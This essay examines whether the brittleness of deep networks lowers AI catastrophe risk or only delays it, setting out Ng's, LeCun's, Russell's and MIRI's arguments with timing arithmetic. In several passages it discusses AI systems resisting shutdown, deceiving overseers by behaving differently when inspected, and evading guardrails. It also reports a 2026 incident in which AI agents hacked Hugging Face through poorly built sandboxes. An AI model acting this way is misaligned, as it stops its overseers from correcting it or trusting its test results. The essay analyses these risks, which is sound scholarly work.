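# Do the limits of deep learning reduce AI risk or only delay it?

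## Brittle networks and the inference to low risk

Deep learning builds AI systems by training a large network of simple units on examples, so that engineers need not write the rules themselves. It became the leading method in AI after 2012. Its successes came with odd failures, and during the 2010s many machine learning researchers concluded from those failures that catastrophic AI did not deserve their attention. A smaller group, whose best-known member was the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, accepted much of the technical criticism but rejected that conclusion. They thought the limits of deep learning showed only that dangerous AI was not close, not how dangerous it would be when it arrived or how long people would need to prepare.

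The worst outcome is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Much of the argument concerns superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. Surveys of researchers often use a different threshold, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The threshold has changed over the years, and the survey described in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) used a lower one, AI that could do most professions about as well as a typical person.

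Safety researchers thought a capable system might be dangerous because of misalignment, which means pursuing aims that its makers or users did not intend. Russell argued in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that nobody can state human aims completely and correctly, and that a superhuman system working from a faulty statement of them could do harm that its makers can neither foresee nor stop.

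The public dispute took shape in 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* and Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking voiced similar fears. AI researchers responded in the press, often with some irritation. In August 2015, Muehlhauser (2015) began a running list of rejoinders to them in *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks*. He gave the tag "timelines" to six of the nine rejoinders he had written himself, so the most common disagreement was already about when advanced AI would arrive. In September 2016, a panel of seventeen for Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI reported in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* that it saw no imminent threat to humankind (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016). A year later the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had sat on that panel, complained in one of a series of essays of "hysteria"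 about how powerful AI would become and how quickly (Brooks, 2017). Russell's book *Human Compatible* came out in October 2019, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell soon responded to it in the New York Times. The reviewer in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) thought the book was important partly because a scientist of Russell's standing had written it.

### How a network learns a shortcut

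Marcus (2018) describes in *Deep Learning* how a neural network is trained. The network has input units that represent things like the pixels of a picture, several layers of hidden units, and output units that represent the possible answers, all linked by connections of varying strength. Engineers show the network a labeled picture and compare its answer with the label. An algorithm called back-propagation calculates how much each connection contributed to the error, and a procedure called gradient descent then adjusts every connection slightly to reduce the error. Engineers repeat this many times. The network that set off the boom in 2012 had 60 million adjustable values and was trained on roughly a million distinct pictures in about a thousand categories.

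This procedure doesn't specify which part of the picture the network should use, so any feature that predicts the label will reduce the error, whether or not the engineers intended it. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, gave this problem its usual name. Shortcut learning is learning a feature that happens to predict the right answer in the training data instead of the intended one. If nearly all the cows in the training pictures stand on grass, a network can score well on "cow" by detecting grass.

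Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset in which they controlled the shortcut. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The network had to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds appeared over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. Of the 4,795 training pictures, only 56 showed a waterbird on land.

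A rule that looked only at the background would be right on 95% of these pictures and wrong on every gull in a forest. An ordinary network started out close to that rule. After one pass through the training pictures, it classified 93.8% of the test pictures correctly on average, but only 6.7% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. After 300 passes, it classified every training picture correctly and its test average had risen to 97.3%, but its accuracy in the worst combination was still only 60.0%. By then it had evidently learned something about birds. It had probably also memorised many of the rare training pictures, since it got all of those right but got many of the rare test pictures wrong.

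Average accuracy hides these errors. Waterbirds on land make up little more than 1% of the training pictures, and Sagawa and colleagues weighted their average in the same proportions, so a network could misjudge four in ten of these birds and lose less than half a percentage point. Engineers usually test a network on new pictures with the same mix of backgrounds, so they would see 97% accuracy and have no reason to try a different mix, which is the only kind of test that exposes the shortcut.

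The failure is a case of brittleness, the tendency of a trained system to fail when its inputs differ slightly from its training examples. Sagawa and colleagues repaired much of it. They trained the network to minimise its error on the worst combination instead of its average error, stopped training before it fitted the training pictures perfectly, and raised accuracy on the worst combination to 86.0%. But this method only works if someone knows, at least roughly, which feature is misleading and can sort the training data accordingly.

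### The limits critics named in the 2010s

Real photographs cause the same trouble as artificial images with pasted birds. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed a commercial image recogniser a cow on a beach, and it returned the labels "water", "beach" and "seashore" but not "cow". They then trained a network on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. It misidentified 19% of the animals at the cameras it had learned from and 41% at new cameras in the same region, with the same species. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the errors to 8% and 20%, but the rate still more than doubled at new sites, so the background was not the whole explanation.

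The often-repeated example of a network that told wolves from huskies by the snow is better evidence of how well people spot a flawed network than of how networks usually go wrong. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained that classifier badly on purpose to see whether people would notice. They picked 20 training pictures so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Ten of 27 graduate students with machine learning training said they trusted the classifier, and three still did after seeing which parts of the image drove its answers.

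Critics also pointed to adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes, often invisible to a person, that completely change a network's answer. Geirhos and colleagues thought these were at least partly another case of shortcut learning, because the changes alter faint patterns that do predict the label. Dataset artifacts, which are accidental regularities left by the way people collected the data, caused similar trouble in language. In one standard test, a model had to say whether two sentences contradicted each other. The crowd workers who wrote the contradictions had often used words like "never" and "nobody", so a model could score well by spotting those words. In medicine, a network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital the scan came from, sometimes by a metal token in the picture, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there.

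Critics also complained that deep learning systems were narrow. Marcus described a system that had learned to play the brick-breaking video game Breakout, then failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen. Writing in Communications of the ACM in 2017, Edinburgh AI researcher Alan Bundy observed that AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players, could only play Go and needed a human to move the pieces.

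Critics attributed much of this to a lack of common sense. Marcus cited an experiment in which adding one irrelevant sentence to a short passage cut sixteen systems' average accuracy on questions about it from 75% to 36%. He also doubted that such systems could work out who is leaving in "John promised Mary to leave" as opposed to "John promised to leave Mary". *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) likens his ten challenges for deep learning to Hubert Dreyfus's survey of AI's failings in an earlier round of the same argument.

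These findings describe networks from roughly 2012 to 2020, most of which had a single task and a single set of labelled examples, so the figures should not be read as a description of AI now. Some of the tests are still used. *WildIng* (2026) uses the wildlife pictures of Beery and colleagues to study recognition across continents. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that, on the waterbird pictures, most of the existing repair methods it compared still lose accuracy when the species within the rare group change.

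### From brittle systems to a low risk

Sceptics seldom wrote out in full how they got from these failures to a low risk of catastrophe. Put together from several of their articles, the reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Current deep networks are brittle. They do well on inputs that resemble their training examples and badly on others.
2. The brittleness comes from the method, which picks up correlations where a person would form a concept. More data and bigger networks will not remove it.
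3. An AI system able to cause a catastrophe would need general competence and common sense. It therefore waits on discoveries that nobody has made, and it is not coming soon.
4. What is not coming soon is not a serious risk. (The reply attacks this step.)
5. So the risk of an AI catastrophe is low, and researchers should attend to other problems.

Marcus's paper is mainly a case for steps 1 to 3. He argued that deep learning would need to be combined with other techniques to reach general intelligence, but he presented his challenges as limits of deep learning "thus far". Devdatt Dubhashi and Shalom Lappin, in the same issue of Communications of the ACM as Bundy, made the whole argument. They wrote that nearly all recent advances had depended on large labelled datasets and that all had come in narrow tasks, which made a jump to superintelligence "more than fanciful". They put the probability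 of superintelligent agents of the kind Bostrom feared at "exceedingly small, at least within the foreseeable future". A small probability within the foreseeable future is a claim about when such agents will appear, and it is compatible with a large probability afterwards.

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, took step 4 almost explicitly. In 2016 he surveyed 193 fellows of the main American AI society with a single question: when will we achieve superintelligence? According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 replied. None said within 10 years, 7.5% said in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% said in more than 25 years, and 25% said never. Etzioni treated 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and reported that few experts believed AI to be a threat to humanity. Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), pointed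 out that the survey had not asked about threats, and that Russell himself was worried even though he had answered "more than 25 years".

Four quantities help to show what step 4 assumes. The arrival date is the date at which AI capable of causing a catastrophe exists, and a "timeline" is a forecast of it. Preparation time, or lead time, is the time needed to find safeguards and put them in place. Conditional risk is the probability of catastrophe given that dangerous AI arrives at a certain date. Eventual risk is the probability that AI ever causes a catastrophe, summed over all arrival dates:

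eventual risk = Σ P(arrival at date *t*) × (conditional risk at date *t*)

The sum runs over every date *t*. Steps 1 to 3 concern only the first factor, moving probability from earlier dates to later ones. The sum shrinks only if the conditional risk is lower at the later dates or some of the probability moves to "never". Brittleness does not by itself establish either of these. Russell added that when to start work depends on preparation time as well as on the arrival date, as it would with an asteroid due in fifty years. His point is compatible with all three steps.

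### Impossible, distant or harmless

Not every sceptic relied on step 4. Some held that dangerous AI is impossible, others that it is distant, and others that advanced AI would be harmless when it came. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists these as separate objections, but sceptics often made them in the same paragraph. Evidence that networks are brittle supports only the claim that dangerous AI is distant.

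If dangerous AI is impossible, the eventual risk is zero. The philosopher Luciano Floridi came close to calling it impossible in the Financial Times, where he told readers that Musk was mistaken and appealed to the limits of the Turing machine, Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer (Floridi, 2016). The Stanford panel wrote that no race of superhuman robots was "on the horizon or probably even possible", which adds a claim about possibility to one about timing. Russell complained that the panel gave no argument for the claim about possibility. A network's failure to recognise cows on beaches cannot support that claim, because it shows only a limit of one method at one time. Bundy, himself a sceptic, thought general AI possible in principle because he saw nothing in human cognition beyond scientific understanding.

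The claim that general intelligence is distant had the most support and the best evidence. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher, compared worry about superintelligence to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Bundy had seen too many waves of AI hype to expect much from the latest, and in answer to a letter in Communications of the ACM he repeated that general intelligence "still looks distant". *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes Brooks, who thought that people worried about AI had mistaken real progress in one part of the field for progress towards a mind with a will of its own.

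The claim that advanced AI would be harmless is about the risk if it arrives, so an early arrival would not refute it. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes Etzioni's version, that the dystopian picture "equates intelligence with autonomy". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning then at Facebook, said that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. Russell answered that almost any aim would lead a machine to preserve itself, because it cannot achieve the aim once switched off.

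In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, Mitchell (2019) argued that general AI is both far off and unlikely to be dangerous. She mentioned the timescale, "many decades, if not centuries", only in a parenthesis. Her main argument was that general intelligence cannot exist without common sense, values and social judgment, and that these would temper whatever a machine set out to do. Russell's point about preparation time does not address this argument, but his view, taken from Hume and Bostrom, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal is relevant to it. For example, making a self-driving car a better driver does not lead it to refuse certain addresses. Mitchell conceded that she could not prove her position. The findings about shortcuts do little to support it, since they show systems learning something other than what their makers intended,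 and systems can also learn unintended goals (researchers call this goal misgeneralisation). Geirhos and colleagues mention a program set to learn Tetris that found it could avoid losing by pausing the game.

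## The case that it is too early to work on the problem

Most sceptics who thought general AI was distant concluded that researchers should leave its dangers to a later generation. The best-known form of this view is Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars, which people usually repeat as a claim that general AI is far off. Ng also had another reason for leaving the problem alone, which is harder to answer.

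### What Ng said in 2015 and 2016

In 2015 Ng was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, after teaching AI at Stanford and building it at Google. In an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, a journalist asked him about the warnings from Musk and Hawking. Ng replied that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. In a few hundred years, he said, people may have colonised Mars and be dying from pollution there. If someone asked how he could not care about those deaths, his answer was that "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

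Ng had a technical argument that human-level AI was far off. By 2015, systems that translated between English and Chinese had been trained on nearly all the parallel text in the world, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. Ng inferred that people learn by a very different algorithm, and that human-level AI would need significantly different ideas. This is a better argument than a list of odd failures, because it compares how much two kinds of learner get from the same material. But it concerns the algorithms of 2015, and it doesn't show how long the different ideas would take to find. Ng guessed hundreds of years, maybe thousands, but said he did not know.

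Ng used the comparison again on 9 March 2016 at the Structure Data conference in San Francisco, the day after AlphaGo won its first game against the champion Lee Sedol. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported that he did not object to people starting committees to study killer robots, but did not want to sit on one. The same year, in a Quora answer that HuffPost reprinted as *Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, he added that "we haven't even landed on the planet yet". He wrote that almost all the value of deep learning still came from supervised learning, or training on labelled examples, so the supply of labelled data limited it. Although he had not objected to the committees, on Quora he criticised policy makers, who he thought were already spending resources on "a phantom" out of fear of killer AI when they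 should be preparing for lost jobs.

Ng combined two claims in the 2015 interview when he called evil AI "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that". He gave the distance as the reason there was no useful work to do, but how far off a problem is doesn't determine whether people can work on it. Engineers who design stores for nuclear waste work productively on harms that may be thousands of years off, and many urgent problems have no good line of attack. Members of an online forum noticed this at the time, in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI"). One thought Ng's remark about productive work was accurate even for somebody who had looked into the subject. Another objected that it would be absurd to work on overpopulation on Mars, so Ng was implying more than that he had no ideas.

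### What the comparison with Mars assumes

Overpopulation on Mars is a silly worry partly because it is far off, but also because people would first have to land, settle and multiply, and they have not yet landed. Ng had no such list of steps for AI. He wrote on Quora that everyone in the field hoped for a breakthrough beyond supervised learning and that none of them could predict when one would come. If nobody can predict when it will come, nobody can safely say it is centuries away. Ng could fairly reply that human-level AI would take several breakthroughs, which makes a long wait more likely, though not certain. In the forum discussion, one member said that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the control of advanced AI, reasoned in a similar way. MIRI was not confident that AI would come soon, but the uncertainty also kept it from being confident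 that there was enough time.

Overpopulation would also give a great deal of warning. A colony of 1,000 people that grew by 2% a year, with no new arrivals, would need about 350 years to reach a million, and its growth would be easy to measure. Crowding would worsen slowly enough for the colonists to correct one decade's mistakes in the next, for example by turning ships away. The comparison rests on the unargued assumption that AI would give as much warning, which is disputed (Etzioni later proposed some signs to watch for).

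Overpopulation on Mars would also be an unwanted by-product of a colony that nobody has started. This was Russell's main criticism of the comparison itself, apart from his point about preparation time. He thought Ng was drawing on the intuition that people would never try to move billions of humans to Mars, whereas they were already putting huge scientific and technical resources into ever more capable AI, with very little thought about what would happen if they succeeded. He proposed comparing this instead to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat when they arrived.

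Russell was right that effort is already going into more capable AI. Ng himself was spending Baidu's money on it when he made the remark. But Russell's analogy replaces overpopulation, a slow harm, with a lack of air, which would kill colonists the day they land. He would need a separate argument to show that AI would do harm as suddenly. Ng could also accept the analogy and still point out that nobody has built the rocket, so it doesn't settle how far away advanced AI is.

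The colony analogy also doesn't address Ng's claim about productive work. Colonists need oxygen, and engineers know roughly how to supply it. Nobody in 2015 could say with the same confidence what would make a superintelligent machine safe. Russell's proposed answer was to stop building machines that pursue a fixed objective, but many AI researchers doubted that this was the right way to describe the problem.

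So this part of Ng's case holds up despite the criticism of the analogy, and some of what Russell said later supports it. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) told a United States Senate forum that for most of AI's history researchers had built systems from components they understood mathematically, and could usually predict how those systems would behave. Deep learning replaced this with networks whose internal workings are largely impossible to understand. A researcher who had spent the 1990s making the older kind of system safe might have found that little of the work carried over. Russell also thought language models, the technology behind chatbots, were probably one piece of the puzzle of general AI, and that nobody yet knew the shape of that piece or what the others were. He still concluded that it was far better to prepare now and have time to spare than to prepare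 too late. That argument compares how bad two mistakes would be, but it doesn't establish that early preparation would achieve anything. Judging that requires looking at the record of early safety research.

On the other hand, "I don't know how" describes what one engineer knew in 2015. Somebody has to do research to find out which questions are tractable, and until then nobody can justifiably say that none are. Doing that research is compatible with Ng's remark about committees but not with his complaint about a phantom.

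### LeCun's house cat and the jet airliner

LeCun held a similar view in 2015. According to a member of the same forum, he said in a recorded discussion that human-level AI was not near, that Musk was right to expect important issues once it was near, and that until then people should talk about the matter but not act on it.

LeCun, by then chief AI scientist at Meta, put it more sharply nine years later, in May 2024. After a researcher leaving OpenAI wrote of the urgent need to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, LeCun answered on X that the field first needed "a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat". He explained why to the Wall Street Journal that October, according to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*. A cat has a mental model of the physical world, a persistent memory, and some capacity to reason and plan, and he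 thought the leading AI systems had none of these.

LeCun also compared this urgency to someone in 1925 demanding a way to control aircraft that carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun* quotes him as saying that it would have been difficult to make long-haul jets safe before the turbojet existed. According to TechSpot, he had made a similar comparison on the BBC a year earlier, using 1930 as the date.

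The aircraft comparison makes Ng's point about productive work better than the Mars comparison, which mostly makes the worrier look foolish. It shows that the worrier has no engine to examine. An engineer in 1925 could not have studied how turbine blades fail in a machine that nobody had designed. Some work would still have carried over, such as research on how metals weaken under repeated stress, because any later aircraft would be made of materials that could crack. How much carries over from early AI to later AI is an empirical question that the comparison can't settle.

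The comparison to a cat is less helpful, because it suggests a single scale on which a system must pass the cat before it can approach a person. A system can be worse than a cat at judging a jump and much better than most people at writing software. Whether it can cause a particular harm depends only on the abilities that harm requires.

LeCun did not always follow his own advice to wait for the engine. In a 2023 interview for TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he said he had thought for years about how to make superintelligent systems safe. He proposed that engineers hard-wire certain objectives into a system so that, by construction, it could not produce an output that broke them. He said choosing these guardrails would be somewhat like writing laws for people. In the same answer, he said the field had not begun to solve the safety problem because it had no good design for such a system. If his proposal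 has merit, people can do useful safety work before that design exists.

### Learning from failures, and the failure nobody survives

LeCun told TIME that airliners became very safe through decades of fine tuning and careful engineering. On this view, engineers make a technology safe by building a version, watching how it fails, fixing the fault and building the next one. If AI is like this, it makes little sense to ask for a solution in advance, because safety work starts when there is something to build and continues for as long as people build it.

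The magazine's editors added a note to his answer saying that thousands of passengers died in the trial and error that led to today's aviation safety. Each crash was a disaster, but investigators, other aircraft and a public that wanted changes remained afterward. Refinement works only if people can notice failures and recover from them, and if the lessons still apply to the next design.

MIRI objects that general AI may not let developers correct problems from one version to the next. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) says he told senators that the coming general systems are different and that people can't use the same approach they have used for the last fifty years. He argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable systems. After that, nobody could correct the next version.

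A little arithmetic shows where the disagreement lies. Suppose generation *i* of AI systems brings a probability *p*ᵢ of a failure from which nobody can recover, given that people have come through the earlier generations. The chance of at least one such failure in *n* generations is then

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

To use invented numbers, if *p* starts at 1% and engineers halve it with each generation, the total risk never rises above about 2%, however many generations there are. If *p* stays at 1%, the total risk reaches about 39% after fifty generations. So the optimist's argument depends on engineers learning from the small failures how to make the large one less likely, and learning it quickly enough.

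LeCun replied that his critics imagine someone switching on a slightly flawed superintelligent system that immediately takes over the world. He thought nobody would build one that way, which he compared to building the first transatlantic jet in 1960 and putting a thousand people aboard without testing it. He made the point about pace more explicit in Seoul on 12 October 2026. According to the Korean-language report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he said that AI develops gradually and in many fields, so an AI with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity. He also said that with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jets.

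This is a good answer to anyone who expects a takeover overnight, because if there are many intermediate systems, there should be many failures while people can still contain them. It is a weaker answer to someone who accepts that progress will be gradual. Even then, some system will be the first that could defeat the people overseeing it, and tests on earlier systems only show how systems behave when they could not have succeeded. Russell told the Senate forum that more intelligent systems can also act to pre-empt human interference, and deceive people about their intentions when that serves their objective. A good test result might then mean very little, because such a system, unlike a turbojet, could behave differently when it is being inspected.

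LeCun rejects the premise, and told TIME that there is no correlation between being intelligent and wanting to take over. He gave the example of orangutans, which he said are smart but have no desire to dominate anyone because they are not a social species. Russell's reply is that a machine would resist being switched off even without a desire to dominate, because staying on would help it achieve almost any aim. LeCun's confidence in refinement therefore depends a good deal on his separate belief that advanced AI would be harmless by default. Someone who doubts that belief has much less reason to treat aviation's safety record as a guide to AI.

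That record can also support the other side. Russell wanted developers to have to show regulators that their systems are safe before releasing them, and he cited aviation, nuclear power and medicines as fields that already work this way. Rules and institutions would keep LeCun's untested jet off the runway. LeCun's own claim about Seoul's jets and AI depends on the condition "with proper safety standards", and somebody has to write those standards before the system that needs them arrives.

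### What Ng and LeCun say in 2026

By December 2023 Ng had largely stopped arguing from distance. His statement to the same Senate forum, the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, leaves Mars out and argues that extinction is wildly improbable. He could see no plausible path to it, and compared the demand for a disproof to a demand for proof that radio waves from Earth won't lead space aliens to wipe people out. He then worked through an example covering the next hundred years:

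1. A leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 0.1%.
2. The other leading systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it: less than 1%.
3. The rogue system gains the means to kill everyone: less than 1%.

Multiplying these gives one chance in ten million. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and its assumptions debatable. The second figure may rest on the weakest assumption. It has to be the chance that the other systems fail given that one has already gone rogue, and if companies train their systems in similar ways, a fault in one makes the same fault in the others more likely. Raising that figure to 50% and keeping the others fixed gives one in 200,000, which is still small but fifty times larger. The first figure is at least as open to dispute.

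The statement also departs from what Ng had said about productive work. He now wrote that there was important work to do on concrete risk scenarios, including catastrophic ones, and asked Congress to fund government agencies to do it. He proposed listing the steps that lead to a catastrophe and estimating each one.

Ng's conclusion about extinction has not changed since. On 17 September 2026 he told Bloomberg TV that such warnings were "much more science fiction than science", and accused the industry of stoking fear to gain publicity and shape regulation. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, compared this with his Senate statement and found that the wording had barely changed. But both the statement and the interview came after his reasons changed. In the interview he also acknowledged real risks such as cyberattacks and wanted the industry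 to work on "practical engineering problems", according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*.

The change is clearest in a talk Ng gave in New Delhi on 22 October 2026, reported in NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026). Ng now used the comparison with aviation himself. He said people can't control aeroplanes perfectly but have learned to control them pretty well by repeatedly finding and fixing problems, and "we are now in the middle of that process with AI". He also said there was important engineering work to do to corral AI systems. In 2016 he had compared the problem to one on a planet where nobody had landed yet, but by 2026 he was describing work already under way. Ng might reply that he meant superintelligence in 2016 and today's software in 2026, but then he needs a reason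 other than distance to be confident about superintelligence. The only one he gave in New Delhi was that "technology just doesn't work that way".

Ng and LeCun both responded to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, hacked the code-hosting platform Hugging Face. Ng saw engineering problems to solve, and credited OpenAI with now taking its agents' security much more seriously. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents were "totally preventable". He said the agents had done what people asked of them, and blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed-off environments that should have contained them.

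The incident fits their picture of refinement, since people recovered from it and started on repairs, but it fits less well with the idea that the work can wait. If the hack was totally preventable, there was productive work to do beforehand, and a leading company had not done it. LeCun also told Forlini that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity, which is a reason to worry about any plan that relies on those labs to catch each failure while it is still small.

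LeCun's overall view has hardly changed. He is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and at Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September 2026 he repeated that language models are very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026). But he has narrowed some of his claims. In Seoul he said that current AI reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. That exception is large, and it includes software, where the agents did their damage. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he said that current systems don't come close to animals "at least in their understanding of the physical world and ability to plan", a more careful claim than the one about the cat.

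He had no doubt in that conversation that machines will one day match people in every domain, but he thought this would take a few conceptual breakthroughs. One of his reasons is an old complaint about AI, that it is brittle, which he applies to language models. Companies train these models on expert answers to common questions, but there are always many less common questions that the training did not cover, and on those a system that had seemed amazingly smart suddenly looks stupid. He wants to replace language models with systems built around a "world model", which predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an imagined action. Given a target, such a system could search for a sequence of actions that reaches it.

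That machine would plan how to achieve an objective people have given it, which makes it much closer than a chatbot to the kind of machine Russell warned about in 2019. LeCun expects people to stay in charge of such systems, even those that are better than people at solving individual problems. His guardrails are meant to ensure this, and researchers can begin now to use small planners to study whether a capable one could find a way around them.

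## Russell's reply that preparation time matters as well as arrival date

Ng and LeCun both reasoned from how far off advanced AI was to how soon anyone should work on its dangers. Russell thought they had left out a quantity. In 2019 Russell wrote that the right time to worry about a serious problem depends on when it will occur, but also on how long people will take to prepare and implement a solution. He was willing to suppose, for the sake of this argument, that superhuman AI was a long way off. Written out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

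1. Superhuman AI is possible, and people are putting huge resources into building it.
2. If it works as AI does now, by pursuing a fixed objective that people specify, it could be catastrophic, because people can't specify their objectives completely and correctly.
3. Safeguards take time to find and put in place, and nobody can say in advance how much.
4. The safeguards have to be ready when the system arrives, because people may not be able to correct it afterwards.
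5. So a distant arrival date is not, by itself, a reason to put off the work.

Anyone who thinks advanced AI would be harmless will reject step 2, and arguments about timing should not change their mind. Russell was answering people who accept that the danger would be real but dismiss it because it is distant. His argument removes one reason for waiting, but it doesn't establish that anyone should start today. That depends on how long preparation would take and how soon advanced AI would arrive.

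### The latest safe start

The core of the argument is a subtraction:

latest safe start = arrival date − preparation time

If dangerous AI arrives in 2049 and safeguards take 30 years to develop, work has to begin by 2019. Evidence that deep networks are brittle affects only our estimate of the arrival date. If someone moves that estimate to 2069 because of the evidence, the latest safe start moves to 2039, but the safeguards still take 30 years.

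Nobody knows how long preparation will take, so a planner has to consider several possibilities. Suppose that AI arrives in 2069 and preparation is equally likely to take 10, 30 or 50 years (invented figures).

| Work starts | Ready if it takes 10 years | Ready if it takes 30 years | Ready if it takes 50 years | Cases in time for 2069 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2029 | 2049 | 2069 | three of three |
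| 2045 | 2055 | 2075 | 2095 | one of three |
| 2068 | 2078 | 2098 | 2118 | none |

The average preparation time here is 30 years. A planner who relied on that average would start in 2039 and be too late in one case out of three. Being ready in every case requires planning for the longest preparation time, though a planner who accepts some risk can start later.

The arrival date is uncertain too. Suppose it is equally likely to be 2039, 2069 or 2099, whatever the preparation time. The average is still 2069, but there are now nine equally likely combinations of arrival date and preparation time. A start in 2019 is early enough in seven of them, a start in 2045 in four, and a start in 2068 in two. Uncertainty about arrival therefore gives some support to both sides, because even an immediate start might fail and a very late one might succeed.

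Sceptics can also subtract preparation time from the arrival date. Ng guessed that human-level AI might be hundreds of years away. If it arrives in 2300 and preparation takes at most 50 years, nobody needs to start before 2250. To answer this, Russell has to argue either that AI has a reasonable chance of arriving much sooner or that preparation could take centuries. The first claim is easier to defend, since Ng himself said that nobody could predict the next breakthrough. Someone who thinks AI has a 90% chance of arriving in 2300 and a 10% chance of arriving in 2069 still faces a 10% chance of being unprepared if the work waits until 2068.

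The subtraction also treats preparation time as fixed, which it isn't. Engineers who can examine a design may finish sooner than people who have to guess at it, as LeCun argued with his turbojet example. If each year of waiting shortens the remaining work by a full year, the work finishes on the same date either way. In the 50-year case in the table, a start in 2045 would be as good as a start in 2019 only if those 26 years of waiting cut the work from 50 years to 24. Whether waiting shortens AI safety research that much is an empirical question that Russell's argument doesn't settle.

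Preparation time also depends on how many people are working on the problem. In 2016 Dafoe and Russell wrote that the mathematician Norbert Wiener had clearly stated the problem of machines with badly specified objectives in 1960, and that it remained unsolved. Those 56 years are longer than any preparation time in the table, but they tell us little about how long a serious effort would take, because very few people worked on the problem for most of that period.

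Some people accept all this but expect the work to happen in time anyway. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that the "culture of safety in advanced societies" would eliminate the serious risks from AI, so nobody needed to call attention to them. Russell replied that a culture of safety, when it works, consists of people pointing out possible failures and finding ways to prevent them. He added that the same culture had produced Chernobyl and Fukushima. Pinker could still say that most industries become safer over time, but somebody has to do the work that makes them safer, and he was advising against the warnings that prompt it.

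Russell once believed something similar. He told the German newspaper Handelsblatt (2026) that the first edition of his textbook, in 1994, had a closing section titled "What if we succeed?" At the time he thought AI was very far from posing any risk, and that researchers would find ways to prevent the risks once they became visible. He changed his mind on a sabbatical in Paris between 2012 and 2014. He said the field still had no real roadmap to general AI, but he could see that one might be emerging. So he began working on how to keep control of such systems while he still thought nobody knew how to build them.

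### Testing the asteroid comparison

To illustrate his point, Russell asked whether people would wait until 2068 to start on a solution if astronomers detected a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069. He thought a worldwide emergency project would begin at once, "because we can't say in advance how much time is needed".

A rough calculation shows what waiting would cost. Suppose the asteroid is heading for the centre of the Earth, and engineers want to move its path sideways by one Earth radius, about 6,371 km. Treating the path as a straight line and ignoring gravity, the change of speed they need is

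push = 6,371 km ÷ time left before impact

Ten years before impact, deflecting the asteroid requires changing its speed by about 2 cm per second. One year before, it requires about 20 cm per second, ten times as much. Real orbits change these figures, since a push along the orbit also alters when the asteroid reaches the crossing point. Engineers can calculate that too, so they can work out how much more of a push a delay would require.

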